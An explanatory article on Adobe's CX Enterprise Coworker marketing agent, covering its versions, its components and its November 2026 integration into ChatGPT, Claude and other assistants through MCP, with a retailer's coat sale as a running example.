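# Adobe's CX Enterprise Coworker agent inside ChatGPT, Claude and other AI platforms

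## What is Adobe's CX Enterprise Coworker?

Adobe CX Enterprise Coworker is an AI agent for marketing work. Adobe sells it to businesses that already run their marketing on Adobe software. CX stands for "customer experience", the industry's term for a company's dealings with its customers. An employee describes a goal in ordinary language, such as promoting a sale, and Coworker works out the steps, carries them out in the company's Adobe applications and returns the result for review. Coworker went on general sale in June 2026. On 4 November 2026, Adobe announced that it had integrated the agent into AI platforms from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, so marketers can use it from assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT.

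### The marketing software underneath

Large companies use Adobe's marketing software to gather what they know about their customers and decide who receives which message. When it unveiled Coworker, Adobe (2026) said that more than 20,000 brands use its products in this way. Much of the software runs on Adobe Experience Platform, which combines a company's customer data from all its sources. According to B&T's *Adobe's Experience Platform AI Assistant Is Now Available To All*, the platform helps organisations build a single view of each customer and reach them on every channel; its users include Coca-Cola, General Motors and Marriott International.

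When Coworker went on sale, Adobe (2026) explained it with the example of a retailer's seasonal promotion, which also shows what the applications do. The retailer might want to clear its winter coats in February. Its shops, website, email system and loyalty scheme each keep separate records of what customers do. A customer data platform, such as Adobe's Real-Time CDP, joins these records into one profile per person. The marketing team uses the profiles to create an audience, which is a group of customers selected by rules, such as everyone who bought a coat more than two years ago and has agreed to receive email.

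The team then uses Adobe's Journey Optimizer to design a journey, a planned sequence of messages and decisions that each customer passes through. The coat buyers get an email on Monday. On Thursday the software removes anyone who has ordered and sends everyone else a reminder in the retailer's app. After the sale, an analyst uses another application, Customer Journey Analytics, to see which messages led to purchases.

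People have mostly done all of this by hand. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools over several steps to reach a given goal. An ordinary chatbot could write the coat email, but an agent can also look up the audience, place the email in a journey and check whether the same people are about to receive a message from another campaign.

To do that, the model needs access to other software. A connector is a ready-made link between an AI platform and an outside service. Many connectors rely on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard Anthropic introduced that lets an AI application find and call tools run by another system. For example, an agent can use MCP to get a list of Journey Optimizer's operations and then use one on the coat campaign. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets AI agents from different makers pass tasks to one another. A marketing agent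 could use it to ask the retailer's inventory agent how many coats are left. Adobe built Coworker on both standards.

### From AI Assistant to Coworker

Coworker is Adobe's third attempt in about two years to put a language model into this software. The first was AI Assistant, a chat panel inside Experience Platform. Adobe (2024) previewed it at the Summit conference in March 2024 and made it generally available on 6 June, with General Motors and Hanesbrands among the early users. It answered questions about how the products work and about the customer's own set-up. It could not yet generate content or audiences, which were still listed as coming features, so the retailer's staff could learn from it how to build a coat audience but had to build it themselves.

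A year later, at Summit in March 2025, Adobe previewed Agent Orchestrator and a set of specialised agents. Hershey, Lenovo and the PGA Tour worked with the agents before general release, according to MarTech's *Adobe makes AI agents and orchestrator generally available*. Adobe made the orchestrator and agents generally available on 10 September 2025 (Adobe, 2025). Gilbane, a publication on content technology, listed six agents at the time, one each for audiences, journeys, experiments, data analysis, website faults and product support.

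Adobe's security overview of October 2025 describes how this system handled a question (Adobe, 2025). A reasoning engine checked the question against Adobe's usage rules and the user's permissions, then sent it to a language model, which chose one or more suitable agents. The engine collected their output and returned one answer. For questions about the company's set-up, the responsible agent worked only with descriptions of objects. It could report the name, rule and size of the coat audience, but it did not query the customer profiles in that audience.

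Adobe unveiled Coworker at its Summit in Las Vegas on 20 April 2026. On the same day it presented CX Enterprise, the wider suite that includes Coworker and combines AI agents, skills and MCP access points, according to PYMNTS's *Adobe Launches AI Agents to Automate Marketing Workflows*. SiliconANGLE (2026) described Coworker as a layer that coordinates several agents and can turn a business objective into a sequence of actions. Adobe promised general availability "in the coming months" and made Coworker generally available on 10 June.

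Coworker runs on the "CX Enterprise harness", which Adobe describes on its product page as an evolution of Agent Orchestrator. A harness is the program around a language model that supplies it with instructions and data, runs the tools it calls for and starts the next round. The older agents each handled a single task by question and answer. Coworker takes a goal and a set of limits and can then perform many actions in a row. According to Adobe's *About Coworker Chat*, users can still do everything they could do in AI Assistant.

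Adobe is moving eligible companies from AI Assistant and the older agents to Coworker "on a rolling basis", according to its *CX Enterprise Coworker Trial*, and some keep the old tools in the meantime. Companies in the trial get Coworker automatically. A company that wants AI Assistant back must email Adobe, which will consider the request. Two retailers with the same Adobe applications may therefore have had different assistants in the autumn of 2026.

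Coworker has also kept gaining capabilities since June. On 3 September, Journey Optimizer added MCP tools for managing content, according to Martech Notes' *Adobe Journey Optimizer adds Content Management MCP tools to CX Coworker* (2026). They let Coworker work on message templates, landing pages and the text inside messages, which a coat promotion would largely involve.

### The six components

Adobe's *Introducing CX Enterprise Coworker* divides the agent into six components. The coat sale makes their abstract names easier to understand.

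The business taxonomy is a store of the company's own definitions. At set-up, Coworker loads audience definitions, campaign logic, brand terms and journey designs from the Adobe applications, and a company can add its customer relationship system or data warehouse. If the retailer already has an audience of "lapsed outerwear buyers", Coworker can find and use it. This helps because large marketing departments can easily end up with near-identical audiences under different names. Adobe promises that Coworker will search existing audiences, flag duplicates and follow the company's naming conventions.

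Governance means that Coworker inherits the roles, permissions, data policies and brand guidelines that administrators have already set in other Adobe applications. If the retailer bars the use of loyalty-card purchases for advertising, that rule should also apply when the agent assembles the coat audience.

Long-term memory keeps business context from one session to the next. For example, the team might correct Coworker once to say that the retailer's winter season starts in October, and Coworker would still apply the correction a year later. Adobe says that colleagues and agents share this memory and that past campaign results can enrich it. Adobe's *Get started with Coworker Chat* shows a more limited user-facing feature, a list of stored preferences that a user can edit, delete or switch off.

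Skills are sets of instructions for particular kinds of task. Coworker loads a skill automatically when it fits the request, and users can also start one by typing a slash. Users can read each skill's definition file, and companies can adapt the steps. For example, the retailer might add a rule to its promotion skill that excludes anyone who returned a coat in the past month. Skills come bundled with connections to outside tools in packages that Adobe calls plugins.

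The workflow builder lets a team define a process in plain language. The team can set the goal, where a person must give approval, how much Coworker may do alone, and whether the steps follow a fixed order. For the coat sale, the retailer could require the legal department to approve the discount wording and let the agent choose the subject lines.

Finally, team collaboration is a shared workspace where people approve and hand off work in one conversation. The designer, analyst and campaign manager would all see the same coat campaign there instead of sending each other drafts.

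This list works better as a sales description than as an account of how the product is built. Adobe has already changed the grouping on its product page, which now lists five parts, with taxonomy and memory largely merged and MCP connectivity listed separately. Adobe describes Coworker Projects, one of the agent's three versions, in almost the same terms as the workflow builder, with custom workflows, approval checkpoints and adjustable autonomy. Most customers cannot yet get Projects, so a retailer that buys Coworker today will probably get less of the workflow builder and the shared workspace than the list suggests.

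### Three versions, and which of them companies can use

The status of the versions in late November 2026, as given in Adobe's *Choose an experience*, was as follows.

| Version | Meant for | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Coworker Chat | Staff of companies that use Adobe's marketing applications | On sale through Adobe's account teams |
| Coworker for teams | Small marketing teams that want to run campaigns quickly | Free trial until 31 December 2026, in North America only |
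| Coworker Projects | Large companies that coordinate work across several teams | Limited |

For most purposes, Coworker Chat is the product. Adobe's legal product description, in force since 30 July 2026, defines CX Enterprise Coworker as access to Coworker Chat and does not mention the other two versions (Adobe, 2026). The customer must also license the Adobe applications in which the agent will work. The retailer therefore needs Real-Time CDP and Journey Optimizer for Coworker to build its coat audience and journey there. If either licence lapses, the retailer may immediately lose Coworker's help with that application.

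Users can chat with Coworker in a full-page workspace and, in some applications, in a panel beside their other work. Adobe lists fourteen applications with the full-page workspace, eight of which also have the panel. Real-Time CDP and Journey Optimizer don't have the panel yet, so the retailer's staff have to leave the screen where they build audiences and journeys to ask Coworker for either. Adobe's help pages conflict on some of the editions for companies that sell to other businesses. They list the business edition of Journey Optimizer, for example, as available in one place and as "coming soon" in another.

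Coworker for teams is a separate application for people who typically don't own any of this software. Adobe says it has the same engine as the full agent, but the company has limited it to creating and launching campaigns. A small coat shop could upload a spreadsheet of past customers and a brand guide, describe the sale, and receive a campaign plan with a series of draft emails. Email is the main channel so far, with paid advertising and social media to follow. The application also connects to the marketing programs Marketo Engage and HubSpot.

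This version started in June as Coworker Campaigns, a name that still appears in some of Adobe's material. In its guide from that period, Adobe said the trial would end on 1 October and warned users not to upload sensitive or regulated data. Users could send themselves proof emails and export the finished campaign as a document, but could not yet send it to customers from the application. Adobe listed that feature as "coming soon", with a planned limit of 5,000 emails a month.

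Projects is the version closest to Adobe's larger promises because it is meant to take work from planning to delivery across departments. Adobe's statements about its availability conflict. The introductory article describes Projects in the present tense and ends by saying that Coworker is available today, but the product page and Adobe's *AI in CX Enterprise applications* both mark Projects as "coming soon". The table's "limited availability" is perhaps the most accurate of the three descriptions, and a company planning its spring campaigns can't count on having Projects.

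### What happens when Coworker receives a goal

A user of Coworker Chat signs in with an Adobe account and picks a sandbox, a separate working area with its own data. Despite the name, a sandbox can be the live production area. The user then types a request. One of Adobe's examples is to build an audience for a spring yoga promotion, and the coat sale would work the same way. The user can also type a plus sign to attach a file, such as the campaign brief, or to point to a specific dataset or journey so the agent doesn't have to guess between similar ones.

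Coworker plans the work. If the user has switched on plan mode, it shows the plan and waits for approval; otherwise it starts right away. It loads the skill for building audiences, reads any attached file and runs queries on the retailer's data. In the audience example, Adobe also mentions that Coworker examines the data model (which fields exist and how they relate), checks compliance and searches for overlaps.

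Coworker does all this in a loop. According to the product page, the harness gives the model the skill files, business context, memory and live tools available through MCP in each round. When a step fails, Coworker tries again. It can also split a large task, for example by working on the coat audience and drafting the emails in parallel, and then combine the results. Adobe writes that Coworker validates its results before returning them, but does not explain what this involves beyond checks like those just mentioned.

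Coworker returns what Adobe calls artifacts, such as a table of audiences that the user can download as a spreadsheet, with a written summary and suggestions for the next step. It can return a journey in the same way. An image on Adobe's landing page for Coworker shows the agent generating one with several email branches and a control group. In the coat sale, the control group would be customers who get no message, so that the retailer can see how many people would have bought a coat anyway. Adobe's training videos, collected in *Get started with CX Enterprise Coworker Chat*, also cover more routine work, such as copying objects between sandboxes or comparing figures while a company moves from one Adobe analytics product to another. These tasks may suit an agent better than the advertised campaigns, because a person can check the result against a known right answer.

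A one-line record above each answer summarizes the activity, such as three skills loaded and one file read. The user can expand it to see the model's reasoning, the queries and the time each step took. If the coat audience looks far too small, the user can start with the queries, which show what data the number came from. A permanent notice under the input box warns users that responses may be inaccurate and should be checked.

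Adobe also describes Coworker acting without a prompt. In the introductory article, the agent monitors competitors' prices, detects a cut, identifies the customers at risk of leaving and drafts an offer for them. If something breaks in a running campaign, it pauses the activities that depend on the broken part, attempts a repair and resumes. For the retailer, this might mean holding back the Thursday reminder because Wednesday's sales data never arrived, so that people who had just bought a coat don't get an email urging them to buy one. But the user guide for Chat covers only work that begins with a person's message, and it is hard to tell from Adobe's published material how much of the unprompted work is available to customers today.

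### The language models behind it

Adobe does not disclose which language model runs Coworker, though it did for the earlier products. AI Assistant used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Adobe said its "agnostic" approach let it choose the best technology for each task. As of October 2025, Agent Orchestrator used OpenAI's models on Azure for customers whose data Adobe hosted in Microsoft's cloud, and Meta's Llama models for those whose data it hosted in Amazon's.

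There are only hints about which models Coworker uses. When Adobe unveiled the agent, it announced a partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA to integrate NVIDIA's Nemotron models as part of an offering for regulated industries, but this does not make Nemotron the standard model. Adobe's licensing terms, *PSLT* (2026), allow customers to connect their own models and make them responsible for the consequences, but do not name any model that Adobe supplies.

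Adobe also publishes a list of the outside companies that process customer data on its behalf. The version dated 28 September 2026 mentions Azure OpenAI as a source of features across Adobe's applications. Its section on AI model suppliers covers products such as Firefly, Photoshop and Acrobat, but not Coworker. All of this is consistent with Coworker still using OpenAI's models through Azure, or using a mix of models that changes with the task. A retailer that needs to know whose model will process its customer data has to ask Adobe before signing a contract.

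## What did Adobe announce in November 2026?

On 4 November 2026, Adobe announced that its customers could use Coworker inside five AI assistants: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini Enterprise, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Databricks Genie. It promised to add platforms from Amazon Web Services (AWS), IBM and Snowflake. It also announced seven connectors, which give Coworker access to outside services such as Amazon's advertising business.

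A campaign manager at the retailer with too many winter coats, who has ChatGPT open all day, can ask there for the audience for the coats. Coworker still does the work in the retailer's Adobe applications, and the answer appears in ChatGPT. The retailer must already have Coworker. Some of this was possible before November.

### The five assistants and the three to come

Adobe's newsroom dates the press release 4 November, and the trade press covered it the same day, including PYMNTS in *Adobe Integrates Marketing AI Agent in ChatGPT and Claude* (2026). The Agile Brand Guide reposted the release as *Adobe Integrates Agentic CX Enterprise Coworker Into AI Platforms from Anthropic, Google* (2026), with a summary that lists the five companies whose platforms already had Coworker and the three that would follow. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *Adobe客戶體驗AI工具全面整合 進駐五大AI平台* (2026), adds the names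 of the individual products. The Amazon product among those to follow is Amazon Quick, an assistant for office work.

The five assistants reach different people. ChatGPT and Claude are general-purpose, and Gemini Enterprise is Google's assistant for companies. Microsoft 365 Copilot is built into programs that many office workers already use, such as Teams, Word and Excel. Databricks Genie answers plain-language questions about the data a company stores with Databricks, so the retailer's analysts are more likely to use it than the people who write the coat emails.

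As 商傳媒 reported, MCP and A2A let Adobe support each platform without rewriting large amounts of code, which helps explain how it could add several assistants at once.

There is no sign yet that Amazon Quick, IBM or Snowflake has joined the list. Adobe's documentation page *MCP servers* (21 November version) names Claude, ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Gemini Enterprise "and more" as places to use Coworker. The three platforms' absence from that page is weak evidence, since the page also omits Databricks Genie.

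The distinction between supported and unsupported assistants is also less strict than the announcement suggests. On the same page, Adobe writes that any MCP-compatible AI platform can connect to any Adobe MCP server, so a retailer that uses another assistant might get Coworker to work in it. But Adobe's conditions call for a "supported" platform, so the retailer probably couldn't expect much help if the connection failed during the coat sale.

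### The seven connectors

The connectors bring outside services into Coworker, while the integrations make Coworker available to people working in ChatGPT and the other assistants.

Databricks Genie is on both lists. An analyst working in Genie can now ask Coworker to build the coat audience. With the Genie connector, a marketer working in Coworker should be able to check how many coats are left, if the retailer keeps its stock figures in Databricks.

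The term "Coworker connector" is confusing because it can mean a link in either direction, depending on who is using it. Anthropic's directory of connectors for Claude includes Adobe's Coworker because, from Claude's side, Adobe is the outside service.

The table shows the seven connectors that 商傳媒 listed. The last column illustrates how each service might help with the coat sale and is not a list of features that Adobe has promised.

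| Connector | The outside service | Possible use in the coat sale |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Ads | Amazon's advertising business | See how the retailer's coat ads on Amazon perform |
| Meta's ads MCP server | Meta's access point to advertising on Facebook and Instagram | See how the coat ads there perform, and perhaps change them |
| Databricks Genie | Plain-language questions about data stored with Databricks | Look up coat stock or shop sales |
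| Snowflake Cortex AI | AI tools for data stored with Snowflake | The same, for a retailer that uses Snowflake |
| Microsoft Work IQ | Context from a company's emails, files and meetings in Microsoft 365 | Find the campaign brief and the discount the team agreed on |
| Demandbase | Data on businesses that may be ready to buy | Find companies that might order coats for their staff |
| RainFocus | Software for running conferences and other events | Invite people who came to the retailer's winter fashion show |

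It is less clear what Coworker can do in these services beyond reading data from them. 商傳媒 reported only that the connectors supply marketing data from advertising platforms, data warehouses and event tools in a predictable format. That would let Coworker detect that the coat ads on Instagram are doing badly, but a retailer would need to ask Adobe, for each connector, whether it can also cut their budget.

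Adobe had already promised two of the seven, Demandbase and RainFocus, in April. Companies could also connect outside tools to Coworker without waiting for Adobe. According to Adobe's guide to Coworker Chat, a user can add an external service as a server in the "Integrations" settings. The main benefit of a ready-made connector is probably that the retailer's staff have less to set up and test.

### What existed before November

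Before Coworker, Adobe had a simpler agent, Adobe Marketing Agent, in other companies' assistants. It answers questions about a company's audiences, journeys and campaign results. In April 2026, Adobe (2026) said the agent was generally available in Microsoft 365 Copilot. It was also in beta in Amazon Quick, the business versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and IBM's watsonx Orchestrate, a platform for running AI agents.

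In its documentation, Adobe described the Copilot version as read-only, meaning that it could look up information but not create or update marketing assets. The retailer's campaign manager could use Teams to ask how many people were in the coat audience or to get a chart of last week's coat sales, but had to open Adobe's software to build a new audience.

Over the next half year, Adobe repeatedly announced that Coworker would work, or already worked, in the same places. When it unveiled the agent on 20 April, Adobe (2026) wrote that Coworker "can operate across" AI platforms from AWS, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft and OpenAI. It repeated this almost word for word when Coworker went on sale in June. In its article introducing the six components, which was online that month, Adobe specified that teams could reach Coworker's shared workspace from Microsoft 365 Copilot, Claude and ChatGPT.

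Later in June, in a release for the Cannes Lions advertising festival, Adobe (2026) said it had "recently announced" the availability of Coworker and Marketing Agent across leading AI platforms, again including AWS. This seems to conflict with the November announcement, which listed AWS among the platforms still to come, meaning Coworker was not yet available in Amazon Quick. The June sentence covers both products, so for AWS it may have been true only of Marketing Agent, the older one.

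In the same release, Adobe said its skills and MCP servers had become generally available in Claude Enterprise and Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork. These let the outside assistant work directly with Adobe's applications instead of handing the job to Coworker. In July, Adobe was still promoting the older Marketing Agent for ChatGPT Work and Codex, two OpenAI products.

The clearest evidence that Coworker itself worked in ChatGPT before November is Adobe's tutorial *1.2.5 CX Enterprise Coworker with ChatGPT Enterprise*, which was online by 29 August. It explains how to add Coworker to ChatGPT as a custom MCP server, using a web address that the user has to get from a contact at Adobe.

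Adobe's *Access CX Coworker Gateway tools* describes a single MCP connection through which assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT could use tools from several Adobe applications. In the version of 13 August, the tools for Customer Journey Analytics and Adobe Analytics were available, but those for Experience Platform, Real-Time CDP and Journey Optimizer were in beta, and Adobe had to enable them for each company. The retailer could therefore have used this connection more easily to analyse its last coat sale than to prepare the next one.

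The following table lists the dates. "First dated evidence" means the earliest dated page on which Adobe or a news outlet describes Coworker as available in that particular product, not counting Adobe's general statements about Google Cloud or AWS.

| Assistant or platform | Marketing Agent in April 2026 | First dated evidence of Coworker | Coworker's status on 4 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Generally available | June 2026 | Available |
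| Claude | Beta | June 2026 | Available |
| ChatGPT | Beta | June 2026; set-up tutorial by 29 August | Available |
| Gemini Enterprise | Beta | November 2026 | Available |
| Databricks Genie | Not mentioned | November 2026 | Available |
| Amazon Quick | Beta | None | Promised |
| IBM | Beta in watsonx Orchestrate | None | Promised |
| Snowflake | Not mentioned | None | Promised |

On this evidence, Databricks Genie was the only platform that had not already had an Adobe marketing agent. Gemini Enterprise moved from the older agent to Coworker. For ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, Adobe appears to have turned an arrangement that only some customers knew about into a standard offer in November.

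For Claude, Adobe seems to have reused an existing listing. The web address of Adobe's Coworker listing in Anthropic's directory still contains "adobe-marketing-agent", and the text still refers to the older AI Assistant. According to the listing, only English is supported.

The change is still more than a new name. According to Adobe, everything available in Coworker is also available through the outside assistants. If this holds in practice, the campaign manager can now ask Coworker in ChatGPT to build the coat audience, whereas the older Marketing Agent in Copilot could only count the people in it. Adobe still runs a separate MCP server for Marketing Agent, so a company could end up with both agents in the same assistant and would have to tell its staff which one to use.

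### Who can use it

An ordinary ChatGPT or Claude subscriber can't use Coworker. In its documentation, Adobe sets these conditions:

- The company has Coworker, and the user has access to it.
- The company has Adobe Experience Platform and at least one of three applications: Real-Time CDP, Journey Optimizer or Customer Journey Analytics.
- The user has access to a supported AI platform.

The retailer easily meets the second condition because it uses all three applications for its coat sale. A private Claude subscriber can find Coworker in Anthropic's public directory and will see a button to add it, but connecting it requires signing in with an Adobe account that has access to Coworker.

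The conditions also exclude some Adobe customers. Adobe offers Coworker Chat in applications such as Marketo Engage and Adobe Target too. A company that has only those applications may be able to use Coworker on Adobe's site, but it does not meet the conditions for using it in ChatGPT. The small coat shop that tries Coworker for teams can't use it in ChatGPT either, because it doesn't have Experience Platform.

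Once a company has licensed Coworker, Adobe's staff configure the agent, connect it to the company's applications and define the approval steps. The company's administrator then gives individual employees access. For companies in the trial, Adobe notifies users inside CX Enterprise when they can begin. To use Coworker in an outside assistant, they will usually still need approval from that assistant's administrator.

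The requirements were nearly the same for Marketing Agent in Copilot. Customers needed Experience Platform, one of the same three applications and a licence for Agent Orchestrator. The November announcement therefore did little to increase the number of companies that can use an Adobe agent in another company's assistant. It mostly gave existing customers a more capable agent and more assistants to use it in.

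Six days later, Adobe brought Coworker to GenStudio, its software for producing marketing content, at no charge to existing customers, Constantin (2026) reported in *Adobe makes CX Enterprise Coworker free for GenStudio customers*. A GenStudio customer wanting to use Coworker from Claude should still check whether it has Experience Platform and one of the three applications.

In an overview of its AI tools from 19 November, two weeks after the announcement, Adobe advises even customers that qualify to use Coworker in outside assistants to start with Coworker itself, which needs no set-up on an AI platform. It suggests the version for ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants to people who would rather keep working there, and direct connections to single Adobe applications if neither works. This advice is probably sensible for the retailer's marketing team, who have Adobe's software open for much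 of the day. The outside assistants may matter more to colleagues who rarely open it, such as a buyer who only wants to know whether the coats are selling.

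## How does a request typed into ChatGPT or Claude reach Adobe's software?

When the retailer's campaign manager asks ChatGPT for the coat audience, ChatGPT's language model passes the request to a server that Adobe runs. Claude works the same way. From start to finish, the path has six steps:

1. An administrator at the retailer approves the connection to Adobe.
2. The campaign manager signs in with her Adobe account.
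3. She types her request, and ChatGPT's model reads the descriptions of Adobe's tools and chooses one.
4. ChatGPT sends a call to Adobe's MCP server.
5. Coworker plans the task, carries it out in the retailer's Adobe applications and returns a result.
6. ChatGPT's model reads the result and writes the answer that the campaign manager sees.

Adobe documents the approval and sign-in in some detail, and the MCP standard sets the format of the call. Much less is public about what Coworker receives from ChatGPT and sends back.

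### Approval and sign-in

According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork Enterprise Admin Guide*, an administrator switches a connector on for the whole organisation, and each employee then links their own account. Administrators can't restrict a connector to one department. If the retailer switches on Coworker for its marketers, the warehouse staff will see it too, though they can't use it without a suitable Adobe account.

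Adobe says an administrator can add an Adobe server to ChatGPT for everyone. If that isn't possible, an employee can turn on the Developer mode setting and enter the server's address for their own account.

The sign-in uses OAuth, an open standard that lets one service act on a user's behalf in another without learning the user's password. The campaign manager follows a link from ChatGPT to Adobe's sign-in page, enters her password there and agrees to the connection. Adobe then issues ChatGPT an access token, a string of characters that represents her identity and the access she has granted. ChatGPT attaches the token to each call, so Adobe's software can apply the permissions she already has.

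People who work for several companies, such as agency consultants, must also pick the right organisation when they sign in. Adobe says choosing the wrong one is the most common cause of sign-in errors. A connection covers one organisation at a time, so Adobe tells a consultant who moves from the coat retailer to another client to disconnect, sign out in the browser and connect again. The Coworker listing for Claude includes a tool for switching organisations, so these steps may be unnecessary there. If the sign-in expires, all calls fail until the user signs in again.

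### How the model finds and calls a tool

Once the campaign manager has signed in, ChatGPT can request a list of the tools that Adobe's server offers. The Model Context Protocol specification (2026), whose current version dates from 28 July, calls this request `tools/list`. Each tool in the reply has a name and a schema, a formal list of the inputs it accepts. Most also have a plain-language description. The server can leave out tools that the user is not allowed to use.

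A tool's description has the most influence on whether the model chooses it, and developers often write the description as an instruction. Composio's *Adobe Marketing Agent MCP* quotes one from the server of Adobe's older agent: "Use this when the user wants to switch to a different sandbox."

This example shows what the entry for a general question tool might look like. The tool's name comes from Adobe's listing in Claude's directory, but the rest is an illustration, not Adobe's text.

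```json
{
  "name": "ask_aep_agent",
  "description": "Answer a question or carry out a marketing task in Adobe CX Enterprise.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "query": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The user's request in plain language"
      }
    },
    "required": ["query"]
  }
}
```

The model receives such descriptions along with the conversation. If the campaign manager asks for a rhyme about coats, none of them fits and the model answers by itself. If she asks for an audience of past coat buyers, this one fits, and the model writes a call. The call below is also an illustration, and it leaves out technical details such as the protocol version:

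```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "ask_aep_agent",
    "arguments": {
      "query": "Create an audience of customers who last bought a coat more than two years ago and have agreed to receive email."
    }
  }
}
```

ChatGPT's model writes the sentence after "query". It may repeat the campaign manager's words or rephrase them.

The server replies with a result, which can contain text, images, links or structured data such as a table. The server can also request more information, and ChatGPT then repeats the call with that information included. If the call fails for a reason the model might be able to fix, such as a date in the wrong format, the server marks the result as an error and describes the problem so that the model can try again.

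Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the model chooses which tool to call. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that applications ask for confirmation. Because these are only recommendations, ChatGPT and Claude can differ in how often they ask for confirmation.

The July version also changed how a server keeps track of a conversation. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a move to a "stateless core", which Anthropic is now introducing across its products. Under the new rules, a server can't treat two calls as related just because they came over the same connection. If the campaign manager selects a sandbox in one call and asks about coats in the next, Adobe's server needs another way to link the two calls. It could store her choice under her Adobe identity, or return a label that the model repeats in later calls.

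The sandbox a user chooses helps determine which data, skills and connected tools a conversation can reach, according to Adobe's *UI guide*. On the older agent's server, the user's sandbox and other settings persist for 90 days, according to Scalekit, a company that connects AI agents to outside services. If Coworker's server does the same, a campaign manager who switched to a test sandbox in January could still be in it when she asks for the coat audience in February.

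### What Adobe's ChatGPT tutorial shows

Adobe's tutorial for ChatGPT Enterprise is the most detailed public example of the whole path from a request to Adobe's software. Its demonstration company, CitiSignal, sells phone, television and internet services and is promoting a fast fibre connection.

After adding the server and signing in, the user sets the context in four messages: list the sandboxes, switch to the right one, list the data views and switch to the right one. A data view is a Customer Journey Analytics configuration that determines which data a report uses and how it presents them. The retailer might have one covering both its shops and its website and another for the website alone, and the two would give different figures for coat sales.

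The user then asks for purchases by product category over the past two months, and for fibre purchases week by week. Next, Adobe has the user test whether customers' preferred film and television genres predict who will upgrade their broadband. The user asks which field stores the preferred genre, and Coworker finds one whose name ends in "favouriteGenre". The user then asks for purchases by genre.

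After this analysis, the user tells Coworker to create an audience of people who download more than 2,000 GB a month on average and prefer science fiction or fantasy. Coworker may report that similar audiences already exist, in which case the user chooses to create a new draft. The user publishes the audience with another message. Finally, the user lists the company's journeys, opens the one for the fibre launch and requests a fall-out report, which shows where customers drop out. In the coat sale, such a report could show that most people leave the journey before the Thursday reminder.

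The table shows where ChatGPT asks for permission in the tutorial. Each time, Adobe tells the user to select "Allow once".

| Task | Permission step |
|---|---|
| Choose the sandbox and data view | None shown |
| Query purchases by category, week and genre | None shown |
| Create the audience | Two, one before and one after the message about similar audiences |
| Publish the audience | One |
| List journeys and create the fall-out report | None shown |

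After the permission step for publishing, Adobe also tells the user to "provide the required permissions" but doesn't explain in the text what these are, so there may be a fourth request.

The tutorial is better as a guide to the software than as an example of analysis. Adobe justifies the audience by saying that heavy downloading correlates with a taste for science fiction or fantasy. But the user never asks about downloads before requesting the audience, and the 2,000 GB threshold first appears in that request. A retailer that chose an audience for coats this way would be guessing, and neither ChatGPT nor Coworker flags the guess in the tutorial.

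### The nine tools in Claude's directory

The Coworker listing in Claude's directory names nine tools. Four list the organisations, sub-organisations, sandboxes and data views available to the user, and another four select one of each. Everything else goes through the ninth, `ask_aep_agent`. Claude therefore has no separate tools for counting an audience, building a journey or publishing either one. It sends the request to Coworker in words, and Coworker carries it out.

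This design makes permission requests harder to interpret. An assistant can easily treat a tool that only reads data differently from one that changes it, but `ask_aep_agent` may do both. In ChatGPT, the permission steps appear only around creating and publishing the audience. If ChatGPT has the same general tool, it presumably uses the text of each call to decide whether to ask for permission. Alternatively, Adobe may give ChatGPT different tools.

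In its exercise for the older Marketing Agent in Claude, Adobe tells users to select "Always allow" when they sign in and when they choose an organisation. That carries little risk for a tool that lists sandboxes, but for `ask_aep_agent` it might let Claude send requests for changes, as well as questions, without the user's approval each time.

It is also uncertain whether the listing leads to the Coworker server or the older Marketing Agent server, because the directory page gives no server address. Some evidence points to the older one. The page's web address contains the old name. PromptArmor, which assesses the risks of such connectors, also lists an Adobe connector for Claude under the Marketing Agent name in *Adobe Marketing Agent Connector Risk*. PromptArmor dates it to 7 April 2026 and gives the same server address that Adobe gives for Marketing Agent.

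The tool names in Claude's listing suggest a newer server than Marketing Agent's. Scalekit lists twelve tools for Marketing Agent, but `ask_aep_agent` is not one of them, and the main question tool is `adobe-marketing-agent-mcp-widget`. Other tools collect feedback, track long tasks, and approve or reject a plan, and Claude's listing has no equivalents. Tools with the same purpose also have slightly different names, such as `core-set_sandbox` on the older server and `core_set_sandbox` in Claude's listing.

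Adobe has probably moved the listing to the Coworker server, but the public evidence doesn't rule out that it rebuilt the tools on the old one. The retailer should ask Adobe which server the listing uses before its administrator approves the connector, because Adobe promises the full range of Coworker's abilities only for the Coworker server. The same check makes sense in ChatGPT, where Adobe made Marketing Agent generally available in the plugin directory in July.

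### Two language models in a row

A request from ChatGPT or Claude passes through two language models, the assistant's own and the one that runs Coworker. The likely consequences below are inferences from this design, not measured results.

Information can get lost between ChatGPT and Coworker. Suppose the campaign manager mentions early in a twenty-minute planning conversation with ChatGPT that the retailer's own staff shouldn't get the sale offer, and later asks for the audience. If ChatGPT's model leaves that rule out of its message to Coworker, Coworker can't apply it unless the rule is also in Coworker's memory or the company's settings.

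The older agent's server shows how little of a conversation may reach Adobe's software. According to Scalekit, its main tool accepts a text request, an optional conversation identifier and settings for running the task in the background. The identifier might help Adobe's agent find its own earlier answers, but not what the user has told ChatGPT, so it is safer to repeat every condition in the message that asks for the audience.

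Information can also get lost on the way back. The campaign manager can check Coworker's queries in Adobe's workspace, but in ChatGPT she depends on what Coworker returns and how ChatGPT's model interprets it. If the coat audience looks too small, she may have to ask for the rule that defines it or open Adobe's software to check.

The second model adds some delay too. For a large task, Coworker's own work probably takes most of the time, so the extra seconds hardly matter. They are more noticeable if the campaign manager only wants to know how many people are in the audience.

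Long tasks can also run out of time, because the MCP specification recommends that assistants set a time limit for each call. The Marketing Agent server can run a task in the background while the assistant checks on it. In Scalekit's example, a program requests a report on overlapping audiences and checks every two seconds whether it is ready. None of the nine tools in Claude's directory is for checking on a background task, so Coworker must finish within the limit or handle long tasks some other way. If the time ran out just after Coworker had created the coat audience, Claude might try again and create a second one. Coworker's search for similar audiences should reduce this risk.

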